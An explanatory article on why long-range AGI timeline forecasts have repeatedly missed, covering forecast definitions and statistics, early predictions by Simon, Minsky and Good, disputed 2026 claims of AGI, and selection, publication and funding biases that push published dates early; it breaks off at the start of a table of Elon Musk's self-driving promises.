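# Missed AGI predictions: optimism, selection effects and track records in projects that run for decades

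## What a long-range AGI forecast says and what counts as a miss

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people can do. Researchers have worked towards it since the 1950s and have been predicting when it will arrive for about as long. These predictions, called timeline forecasts, can give a year, a range of years or a set of probabilities. The dates the field's founders gave all passed without AGI. Some recent dates have passed too, but people disagree about whether those forecasts were wrong, because several prominent figures now say AGI exists.

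Many researchers still expected success soon after the early dates had failed. They may have been fooling themselves, but it may also be that people who expect early success are the ones who choose such work, or that early dates are the ones that get printed and remembered. "Early" and "optimistic" refer only to timing here, and an optimist about dates may dread the result. Some forecasts have also erred in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts covering the previous eighteen months had underestimated the pace of progress.

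### The parts of a forecast

A forecast that anyone can check later has a target, a definition of that target, a date or a spread of probability over dates, and any conditions the forecaster attaches. A forecast the AI Futures Project made in November 2026 has nearly all of these. It predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system able to take over AI research, would probably arrive in 2027, and it gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The first date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, a condition the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. If governments halt frontier development next spring and no such system appears, that forecast will not count as a miss, because its condition was not met.

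The date a forecast gives for AGI depends heavily on the definition. Surveys of AI researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher bar than what most people mean by AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as systems that match people at most economically valuable work. It cites a large survey in which researchers, taken together, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and the "full automation of labor" a 50% chance by 2116. Sarma and colleagues interpret the later milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain some of the 69-year gap. The wording of the questions may also contribute, since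 they report that rewording a question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

Individual forecasters also set different standards for AGI. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks only that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. That leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs. A system could easily meet Mollick's standard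 years before it passed Hassabis's test, but newspapers would report both men as having forecast "AGI".

### Mode, median and mean

Even with the definition settled, "when?" has more than one correct answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI will arrive in one of five years, with the chances below. (A real forecaster would spread the probability over every year; five keep the arithmetic short.)

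| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 30% |
| 2035 | 25% | 55% |
| 2045 | 20% | 75% |
| 2060 | 15% | 90% |
| 2100 | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, 2030. The median is the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, which here is 2035. For the mean, multiply each year by its chance and add up:

0.30 × 2030 + 0.25 × 2035 + 0.20 × 2045 + 0.15 × 2060 + 0.10 × 2100 = 2045.75

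That is late in 2045. The three differ because the distribution is skewed. AGI cannot arrive in the past but might take a very long time, and the small chance of a very late date makes the mean later while barely changing the median. If a forecaster allows some chance that AGI never arrives, the forecast has no finite mean. It still has a median as long as that chance is below 50%, which is one good reason to report medians.

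So this person could honestly answer 2030, 2035 or 2045. If a journalist prints "2030" and the year passes without AGI, the forecast will look like a failure, although the forecaster gave that outcome a 70% chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see about half of her median dates pass without the event, so a serious score has to use the whole distribution.

Real forecasts are skewed the same way. In late October 2026, about 1,900 people on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had a combined median of November 2030 for the first "general AI system", with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The range starts less than three years before the median and ends almost six years after it. Such a range covers only the middle half of the probability. The page for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* labels the ends "lower 25%" and "upper 75%". The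 October median for that "weakly general" system, an easier target, was September 2027, about three years sooner.

### The early predictions

The first forecasters were less precise. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1957 talk that machines would come to handle problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no date for this beyond "in a visible future", but he predicted in the same talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts for the funder Open Philanthropy, reads the talk as a whole to mean that Simon expected highly general AI within a few decades.

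Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, so the deadline was either 1985 or 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the passage goes on to say that people will keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and face-to-face service. The doubt is fair, since Simon was forecasting an economy in which people still had work, which is less than HLMI. But comparative advantage concerns relative productivity, so a person can hold it in a job that a machine does better, if the machine's lead is larger in other jobs. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do was therefore still wrong in 1985.

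Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote cautiously in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within the lifetime of his contemporaries. In 1967 he wrote more firmly that the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is twenty-five to thirty years, that forecast fell due between 1992 and 1997, though he could have argued about what "substantially" meant.

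A much bolder forecast is also attributed to Minsky. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. He wrote a rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". The article is unreliable. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and other researchers the reporter had interviewed complained of imaginary quotations. Minsky later recalled that he had shared a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of his saying so is from 1981. Nobody can now establish what he told the reporter, so the quotation should not count as a missed forecast of his.

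The mathematician I. J. Good made the best-specified early forecast, which also missed. In 1959 he guessed that if anyone built a really useful artificial brain in the next hundred years, it would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the hundred years.

### Which dates count as missed in late 2026

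Nobody claims that a machine of 1985 or 1997 was an AGI, so the founders' dates are misses on any definition. Whether forecasts for the 2020s missed was still disputed at the end of November 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said flatly that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out, and no generally accepted test exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years earlier, with the first large language models, because people could already give them open-ended tasks. In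 *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts his view with those of two pioneers of AGI research. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and Ben Goertzel finds that Astra lacks a creative spark.

The claims grew in November, after the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was here. He named no model and offered no specific evidence in the post (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there were still no cars able to drive themselves in all conditions and no robots to match an untrained eight-year-old (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical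 Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). The proof looks strong. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof's 17 million lines of code through several checking programs, although TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* still called it unconfirmed on 30 November. But a proof is evidence of ability in mathematics, and the "general" in AGI means ability across many fields.

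The people who build these systems also do not agree that AGI has already been reached. In October Hassabis put it two to three years away, and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists what he said was missing in the spring: learning from new experience, dependable memory and consistent reasoning. His successor at the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, still described AGI as the lab's ambition in a 30 November interview, summarised in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Mollick, applying his narrow definition and considering Anthropic's newest model, concluded that AGI had "almost" been reached.

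The verdict on a recent date therefore depends on what the forecaster meant. Someone who predicted "AGI by 2025" was right well before the deadline if they meant Agüera y Arcas's open-ended language tasks, but wrong if they meant HLMI, as LeCun's cars and robots show. Where the forecaster gave no definition, the fair label is "disputed". Metaculus has the same difficulty even though it writes out its criteria in advance. In late October its question on weakly general AI was still open, yet the lower quartile of the forecasts was 23 September 2026, a month earlier. Taken at face value, the forecasts implied about a one in four chance that somebody had already announced a qualifying system, though part of that figure may come from old forecasts that nobody had updated.

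### What a missed date can show

People often conclude too much from a missed forecast, when only the date may have been wrong. Simon predicted in his talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997.

Sometimes the method fails as well. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one, and the government cancelled its funding for the research. Programs now translate such text routinely, but they learned from enormous collections of writing, while researchers in the 1960s relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules. People in 1966 had a good case for concluding that those rules would not succeed, but were wrong if they concluded that machines would never translate.

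Chess also shows that a goal can be the wrong one. Some early researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue met the goal but could do nothing except play chess, so chess was a poor target for work towards general intelligence. Seventy years of missed dates are good evidence that the forecasters were bad at predicting dates, and some evidence against the methods they were using. Critics of AGI sometimes conclude from these misses that nobody can build it, but whether AGI is attainable needs a separate argument.

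Three things could explain why the early dates were so early. If people who expect quick success are more likely to join a field, its members will give early dates even when each of them reasons carefully. Early forecasts may also be remembered more than later ones. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level AI within twenty years and 42% expected it to take more than fifty, but Simon's twenty-year forecast became famous instead of the longer estimates. Finally, forecasters may have reasoned poorly, for example by habitually underestimating how long their own projects would take.

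Selective quotation, self-selection into the profession and errors in reasoning all produce the same early date, but their remedies differ. A reader can address selective quotation by looking for forecasts that nobody repeated. That does not help with self-selection, because those forecasts also come from people who chose to enter the profession, so the reader has to find informed people who stayed out. The error in reasoning is the only one of the three that the forecaster could have corrected alone.

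## Why optimists are more likely to enter the field

How soon people expect AGI affects whether they choose to work on it. Someone who thinks the problem will take fifteen years to solve has more reason to join the field than someone who thinks it will take eighty. Researchers will therefore tend to predict early dates from the day they join, before any of their own projects has run late.

This argument comes from *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI. A person's view of when AGI will arrive depends partly on what they know about AI, and partly on other things, such as their general optimism and how they think technology has developed in the past. General optimism has little to do with expertise, but it makes a person more likely to become an expert. The same selection can happen again within the field, since the AI researchers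 who think human-level AI is feasible soon are the most likely to specialise in it.

### A worked example of entry

A person's estimate of the years left until AGI can be divided into three parts. Shared evidence is what anyone can read, and it moves everyone's estimate equally. Private knowledge is what the person has learned from their own work or contacts. Disposition is anything else, such as temperament, that makes one person's estimate lower than another's when both have the same information.

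Now take a large group of people who could go into AI research, and suppose that their estimates follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 50 years and a standard deviation of 20. Everyone whose estimate is below 40 joins. That cut-off is half a standard deviation below the mean, and about 31% of a normal distribution lies below it. The truncated-normal formula gives the average estimate of those who join:

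50 − 20 × (0.352 ÷ 0.309) ≈ 27 years

Here 0.352 is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off and 0.309 is the area to the left of it. The people who stay out average about 60 years. A reporter who asked everybody would get an average of 50, but one who asked only people working on AI, because they are the experts, would get 27. (The curve also gives 0.6% of people a negative number of years, which would mean they think AGI already exists.)

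The share of that 23-year difference due to temperament depends on why people disagreed. If temperament and private knowledge vary independently and each accounts for half the variance, the cut-off lowers both equally, so temperament contributes about 11 of the 23 years. If temperament accounts for only a quarter of the variance, it contributes about 6.

The people who stayed out of the field also have private knowledge. On average it makes their estimates about five years later than the mean, and in this example it is as reliable as the entrants' knowledge. Pooling everyone's knowledge would therefore bring the estimate back to 50 years. Correcting only for the 11 years due to disposition, and keeping the rest as expertise, would give a little under 39 years because it leaves out what the people who stayed out know. This selection effect doesn't apply to knowledge that people acquire after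 joining, because that knowledge cannot have influenced whether they joined.

A strict cut-off is unrealistic, because people also become AI researchers because they like mathematics or need a job. If these other reasons vary as much from person to person as the estimates do, and count equally in the decision, the entrants' average estimate rises from 27 years to about 35, and the part due to disposition falls from 11 years to about 7. The bias shrinks when people have many other reasons to join, but it disappears only if their estimates have no influence on the decision.

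The example also doesn't show whether the entrants are wrong, because the whole group's estimate of 50 years may itself be mistaken. If AGI arrives after 20 years, the entrants' estimate of 27 will have been the better one, even though optimism helped to produce it. This matters for recent forecasts because Todd found that most of them underestimated the pace of progress. A selected group can be biased towards early dates and still predict AGI too late, if the evidence everyone shared made it seem further away than it was.

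### Choosing among projects

After people join the field, choosing what to work on adds further optimism. Suppose a researcher compares ten routes to AGI, each of which would in fact take 30 years. She estimates each one separately, and her estimates are right on average, with random errors whose standard deviation is 5 years. She picks the route that looks quickest, which is the one with the most optimistic error, since all ten would take equally long. The lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so she will typically expect her chosen route to take about 22 years. Her project will then run about eight years late, even though her estimates were not biased towards early dates.

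Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It weakens when one option is better than the others, because the researcher is then more likely to choose on merit. They simulated a choice among three options whose true values were evenly spaced. With no spacing, the chosen option fell short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With one standard deviation between neighbouring options, the best one was chosen 73% of the time and the average shortfall was 0.54. The article originally gave that shortfall as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction attributes to a mistake in the simulation. The effect therefore fades much more slowly than the article first suggested. Even with two standard deviations between options, when the best one was chosen 92% of the time, the average shortfall was 0.21.

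Errors that apply equally to every option do not add to the overestimate that comes from choosing among them. If the researcher thinks all ten routes are ten years shorter than they are, her forecast is too early, which is the kind of optimism the entry example describes, but she still picks the same route. If half the variance in her errors is common to all ten routes, the overestimate from choosing among them falls from 1.5 standard deviations to about 1.1.

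A researcher who knows about the optimizer's curse can correct for it by moving each estimate towards the average of all the options, and further the noisier the estimates are. In the example, she should move them all the way to the average, since the routes do not differ. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, describes a related case in which the person would see nothing to correct. He assumes that people start with different beliefs about which actions will work and that each rationally chooses the action they think most likely to succeed. Suppose three approaches each have a 20% chance of success, and three researchers rate them as follows.

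| | Hand-written rules | Neural networks | Simulated evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| Ben | 10% | 35% | 15% |
| Cleo | 15% | 10% | 35% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The average of Ann, Ben and Cleo's estimates for each approach is correct. But Ann will work on rules, Ben on neural networks and Cleo on evolution, so each gives their own project a 35% chance, nearly double the true figure. Each also thinks the other two are wasting their time. Telling Ann about this pattern might not change her mind, because she thinks her belief in rules is correct rather than a random error, and that Ben and Cleo have overestimated their chances.

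Van den Steen also showed that people in this position tend to credit their successes to their own choice of action and blame their failures on outside circumstances. This could help explain how optimism survives a missed date. If Ann's project fails, she still believes that she chose the best available approach, so she will think slow computers or a lack of money are more likely to be the cause than the rules. She will sometimes be right, but Ben and Cleo would reason the same way about their own failures, and the three cannot all have chosen the best approach.

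### An experiment with self-selected entrants

A thoughtful entrant might allow for all this by remembering that everyone else in the field also chose to enter it. In 1999 the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published an experiment that tested whether people do this. Participants in groups of 12 to 16 each had $10 and decided in each round whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight people. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost their $10. Chance determined the ranking in half the rounds. Skill determined it in the other half, and most sessions measured skill with a quiz on sport and current events.

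The experimenters recruited half the groups with an ordinary invitation. They told the other recruits beforehand that knowledge of sport and current events would affect their pay, so that people confident of their knowledge could volunteer. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) gives the 1999 results as averages of a group's total profit in a round.

| Recruitment | Ranking by chance | Ranking by skill | Difference |
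|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invitation | $19.79 | $10.83 | $8.96 |
| Invitation mentioning the quiz | $13.96 | −$13.13 | $27.09 |

Each entrant beyond the market's capacity reduces the group's profit by $10. Betting on their own skill therefore drew in about one extra person per round among the ordinary recruits and nearly three among the self-selected ones, who lost money as a group. Camerer and Lovallo also asked participants how many people they expected to enter, and concluded that overconfidence explained the losses better than underestimating the number of entrants did. The self-selected recruits seem to have counted on their own knowledge of sport without considering that the others who answered the same invitation also knew a lot about it. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect.

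Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment in New Zealand and found little support for the result. Most of the original sessions had consisted entirely of men, so they recruited 59 men and 59 women. Average profits were $29.27 when the ranking was random and $26.15 when it depended on skill, a difference that was not statistically significant. Self-selection did not significantly widen the gap. In a further analysis, the self-selected participants entered less often than the others, mainly because the women among them stayed out more. Danková and Servátka think the women's decision was rational, since they did worse on the quiz than the self-selected men. They also found no effect of self-selection on entry in a second experiment, which used an addition task.

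So self-selected groups are not always overconfident, and how they behave depends on the task and on who volunteers. The experiments also measured how people rated themselves against rivals, not when they expected a technology to arrive. Still, reference group neglect has a close parallel in forecasting. A researcher who finds that everyone in her laboratory expects AGI soon may take their agreement as confirmation. But in the strict version of the entry example, all her colleagues would have estimated less than 40 years whatever the evidence was, because nobody with a longer estimate joined.

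### How far apart the groups are

If optimists are more likely to enter, people inside the field should give earlier dates for AGI than people outside it, and AGI specialists should give the earliest. AI Impacts checked this with a collection of public predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date in 13 statements by AGI researchers was about two decades earlier than the median in 16 by other AI researchers. AI researchers in turn gave dates at least a decade earlier than people outside the field, though that comparison includes only six outsiders.

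AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap between the two groups of researchers at about five years for their most optimistic members and at least sixty for their least optimistic. The groups overlap, which a strict cut-off would have prevented, so any filter must be loose. The widening gap doesn't identify the cause, because it fits almost any explanation. If AGI researchers expected everything to take half as long as their colleagues did, they would say 5, 20 and 60 years where their colleagues said 10, 40 and 120, and the gap would grow from 5 years to 60. They could expect this because of what they know or because of their temperament. The predictions were also made over a period of at least twelve years, so some of the gap may reflect when people made them.

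AI Impacts treats the gap between two groups' predicted dates as a rough upper limit on the bias. Part of the gap comes from the outsiders' dates being too late, since pessimists who stay out of the field are counted among the outsiders. In the strict version of the entry example, the dates of those who join are 33 years earlier than those of people who stay out, but only 23 years earlier than those of the group as a whole. Disposition accounts for only 11 of those 23 years, which is a third of the 33-year gap. If the same proportion held between AGI researchers and their colleagues, disposition would make the AGI researchers' dates six or seven years too early.

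The observed gap between specialists' predictions and their colleagues' may not be an upper limit on the selection bias, though. AI Impacts concedes that expertise might push estimates in either direction. If working on AGI teaches people how hard it is, that experience would lead specialists to predict later dates, offsetting some of the bias. The bias would then be larger than the observed gap.

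These differences matter most when someone combines predictions into a single figure. The median for the whole collection fell in the 2030s, but Grace (2015) warned in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that it depended heavily on which groups the collection included. AI Impacts says that selection into groups is not a problem if every group is represented in proportion to its size. But specialists give their views more often, and about 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers.

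Sampling AI researchers more representatively does not correct for optimists being more likely to enter the field. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is good evidence that the respondents resembled the researchers invited. But the invitations went to people who had published at leading AI venues, so they missed anyone who had decided early on that AI was hopeless and gone into another field, such as chemistry. Sarma and colleagues therefore still list the over-representation of optimists as a weakness of expert surveys.

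### Whether insiders simply know more

AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they understand the subject better. AI Impacts admits that its data cannot rule this out, and that the earlier dates are therefore not strong evidence of bias. Dismissing oncologists' views on cancer because people enter oncology hoping to cure it would be odd.

Futurists, who write about the future of technology in general, gave dates about as early as the AGI researchers did. If technical knowledge alone explained the researchers' early dates, the futurists' dates should have been closer to those of the other outsiders. But the collection contains only six statements by futurists since 2000, and the futurists may have been repeating what AGI researchers had told them.

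Better evidence would come from surveying people before they choose a career and then following them. For example, a university could ask all its first-year science students when they expect AGI. If those who later became AGI researchers had given dates twenty years earlier than their classmates did, expertise could not be the reason, because they had none yet. If their dates had matched their classmates' at first and become earlier only after they joined the field, that would rule out selection by initial estimate. Even then, they might have adopted their colleagues' opinions instead of learning facts, or come to believe in a goal on which their careers depended. Separating these explanations would require paying randomly chosen outsiders to study the same evidence and rewarding them for accuracy. This is close to AI Impacts' own standard of comparison, which is what random people would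 predict if they became well informed.

An easier test is to ask AGI researchers for forecasts in other fields. A researcher who also gives unusually early dates for commercial fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars is probably an optimist in general, since knowing about neural networks helps little with predicting either. Forecasts that have already come due can also help, because insiders who know more should be more accurate on questions about the next year or two, while insiders who are optimistic by disposition should repeatedly predict events too early. Neither test would settle the matter for AGI itself because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody has a track record of predicting AGI.

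Little recent evidence compares laboratory staff with outsiders. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, four had left such companies, nine were academics and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Almost all were willing to discuss an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better ones at an accelerating rate, as a natural consequence of automating AI research. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that growth would be explosive.

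The entry argument predicts a difference in this direction, but the interviews cannot show how large it is in years. The sample was also selective. Of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, 157 did not take part. They found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts. An academic who has published on intelligence explosions, even to criticise the idea, has thought about it more than most academics have, so the difference between the companies and universities as a whole could easily be larger than the one in the interviews.

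Seventeen of the 25 interviewees also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, company staff will know things about the state of AI that outsiders cannot, so their early dates will deserve more weight but be harder to check. Such knowledge probably could not justify a gap of decades, however. Seeing a model six months before the public does is a real advantage in forecasting the next year, but it helps much less in judging whether some later obstacle will take twenty years to overcome.

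The public forecasts of late 2026 do not show a gap of that size. Hassabis's dates fall only one or two years before the Metaculus median, though he is just one executive and his definition of AGI differs from the site's. Metaculus forecasters also chose to spend their time predicting AGI, so they may be selected in a similar way.

### How leaving changes the mix

Departures from the field can also keep its average forecast optimistic after a predicted date has passed. Suppose that 100 people join, and that half of them respond to slow progress by moving their estimates much later while the other half barely change theirs. Each year 10% of the discouraged leave, and 3% of the rest. After fifteen years about 10 of the discouraged remain, and about 32 of the others. The optimists have gone from half of the group to three quarters of it, although none of them has become more optimistic. Because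 most of the people who revised their estimates have left, somebody who surveyed the field at both times might wrongly conclude that its members had ignored fifteen years of disappointing evidence.

Departures could also have the opposite effect. Some people join only because they expect quick success, and they may be the first to leave when it does not come. The colleagues who remain would be those who always expected a long project and enjoy the work for its own sake. Others may leave a company because they think AGI is very close and would rather spend the remaining time on safety or regulation. A survey could show which effect is stronger only if it recorded when people expected AGI while they were still in the field and followed them after they left. Field and colleagues' interviews with four former company researchers cannot settle the question, because they covered how AI research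 might be automated, what companies would do with the results and what the risks were, and were not designed to establish why those four had left.

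## Which forecasts are stated, funded and remembered

Most people with an opinion about when AGI will arrive never publish it. The great majority of early AI papers contain no estimate of when the field would reach human-level AI, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less motive to write about it than optimists. If so, Simon and Minsky were unusual in publishing dates at all, and perhaps also in how early their dates were. A private opinion enters the record only if its holder states it and somebody writes it down as a prediction, and readers then forget most of the record. Early dates are usually more likely to be stated, recorded and remembered, although some pressures favour later ones.

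### Who speaks up

People tend to state a belief when they think their audience doesn't share it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", though that probably doesn't reflect what most people think. Similarly, someone who expects AGI at about the same time as everybody else has little to write a book about. This favours unusual dates, whether very early or very late. Which dates are unusual can change, and now that executives announce AGI on stage, a late date may be more newsworthy.

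Worry about AI, on the other hand, favours only early dates. A person who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to talk about its consequences than one who expects it in a hundred, and publishers prefer alarming books. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible, or that the date is too uncertain to guess, has no date to publish.

Anyone who collects stated forecasts risks a skewed sample. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for a recent prediction by each of a list of well-known people in the field. Many had made none, and the predictions it found leaned heavily in one direction. Suspecting a skew towards early dates, the compiler looked for people who disagreed. That helps, but the result then depends on how many dissenters the compiler thinks to look for.

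### Predictions that AI will not arrive

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a public bet about the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a human in conversation. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass by 2029 and Kapor bet that none would. Both predictions have the same deadline, but when contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collected AI forecasts, they recorded only Kurzweil's. Kapor's prediction gives no year in which a computer would pass, so it does not fit easily into a column of years.

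Leaving out such answers makes the average date in a collection too early and can also hide pessimists' errors. In October 2025, forecasters gave an 85% chance of "yes" on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). If an AI does pass, Kapor's forecast will be wrong, but a collection that omits it will not show the error.

The MIRI collection also contained several estimates of exactly 70 years. They came from a group that had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The compilers recorded each "within 70 years" answer as a prediction of 70 years and dropped the other answers. If the question had mentioned 30 years, the collection would have had a cluster of 30-year predictions, whatever the group as a whole believed. AI Impacts later tried to remove such entries.

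Even a complete record of stated forecasts will skew early if people who expect AI later never mention it. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050, and who each expect AI in a different decade of this century. Suppose their expected dates are the midpoints of those decades, from 2005 to 2095, with a median of 2050. The five who expect AI before 2050 will mention it because it is part of the world they are describing, and the other five will leave it out. A reader who searches all ten books will find the dates 2005, 2015, 2025, 2035 and 2045. Their median is 2025, which is 25 years earlier than the median for all ten writers, even though no writer exaggerated and the reader found every stated forecast.

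### How much earlier the published dates are

These filters should affect surveys much less. Respondents usually decide whether to take part before they see the questions, and then answer by default. Most surveys are also anonymous, so taking part is a poor way to promote a view. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with similar public statements and found that the median date in surveys was less than a decade later, "at a very rough estimate".

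The comparison assumes that people who publish forecasts and people who answer surveys would otherwise agree. They may not, because futurists and AGI researchers give early dates and also like to publish them, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of optimists being more likely to enter the field, which AI Impacts puts at "roughly decades", because the optimists who became researchers answer the surveys too.

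The estimate also dates from 2015, when the predictions collected had a median in the 2030s, roughly twenty years away. A gap of under ten years was then less than half the forecast horizon. The Metaculus median for general AI is now about four years away. The gap would be less than two years today if it shrank in proportion to the horizon, which is not guaranteed.

### Lists of famous failures

Readers remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones. In 1960, the year Muehlhauser gives for Simon's twenty-year forecast, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published a widely read paper on partnership between people and computers. He cited a study group's estimate that machines alone would not be able to do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That left about fifteen years to use the partnership, but Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". John McCarthy, a founder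 of AI, said in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". These estimates still look reasonable, partly because they ruled out so little. For the same reason, they were of almost no use to a funder or a student choosing a career, which is a fair reason not to repeat them.

The forecasts people repeat often end up in lists of failures. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) covers 29 people, with one forecast each. All 29 forecasts missed, because Keenable included only misses. Its headline, "12 of 29 named forecasters put deadlines on AI that passed unmet" in the last ten years, could be misread as a failure rate of 41%, but the 12 are the forecasts made since 2016. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of forecasts that came true. The same 29 misses would mean that 73% failed if there were 40 forecasts in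 total, and 7% if there were 400.

Some of the entries may not count as misses. Keenable includes the magazine quotation that Minsky denied, though it notes that he disputed it. It also includes a date from DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg that was only his most likely year. Among the twelve recent forecasters, only the roboticist Rodney Brooks was too pessimistic. He predicted that by 2020 the press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era. The imbalance might mean that forecasters are nearly always too optimistic. It might also mean that people who compile such lists search for predictions that something would happen, and seldom for predictions that it would not.

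Newspapers can also make a forecast appear to move later when it has not. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* objects that several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, compared the old modal date of the forecasters behind the scenario AI 2027 with a newer figure based on medians. If a forecaster's mode is 2030 and her median is 2035, this comparison makes her forecast appear to move by five years even though she has not changed her mind. The forecasters accept some of the blame because they had not prominently reported their old medians or their new mode.

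### Competing for money

Funders also select forecasts, because they choose among applicants who promise different dates. Suppose that ten teams ask for money to build AGI, and that each would need 20 years. Nine make estimates that are right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 years. The tenth is overconfident, so its estimates average 12 years, with the same spread. If the funder backs whichever team names the earliest date, the overconfident team will win about 54% of the time and each of the others about 5%. The winning team may sincerely believe its date, even if the funder chose it because its estimate was too low.

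Applicants who understand this have a reason to exaggerate, and funders who expect exaggeration can make it worse. If a funder assumes that all applicants halve their time estimates, and doubles each one to compensate, an honest team that says 20 years will seem to need 40. The team must say 10 for the funder to arrive at 20. Patrick Winston, who directed the AI laboratory at MIT, described something similar in 1982, recalling that when money was scarce "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

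Funders can protect themselves by paying in stages or by checking how an applicant's earlier forecasts turned out. Both methods work better for short projects. A team that promises AGI in 15 years can spend most of the money before anyone can show that the date was wrong.

### Elon Musk's dates for self-driving cars

Elon Musk's forecasts for self-driving Teslas are the best-documented case of a repeatedly postponed date in AI. In December 2015 he said that Tesla was two years away from a car that could drive itself on any road and in any conditions (Korosec, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, 2015), and he gave many more dates after that.

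| Made in | Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | December 2017 | Missed |
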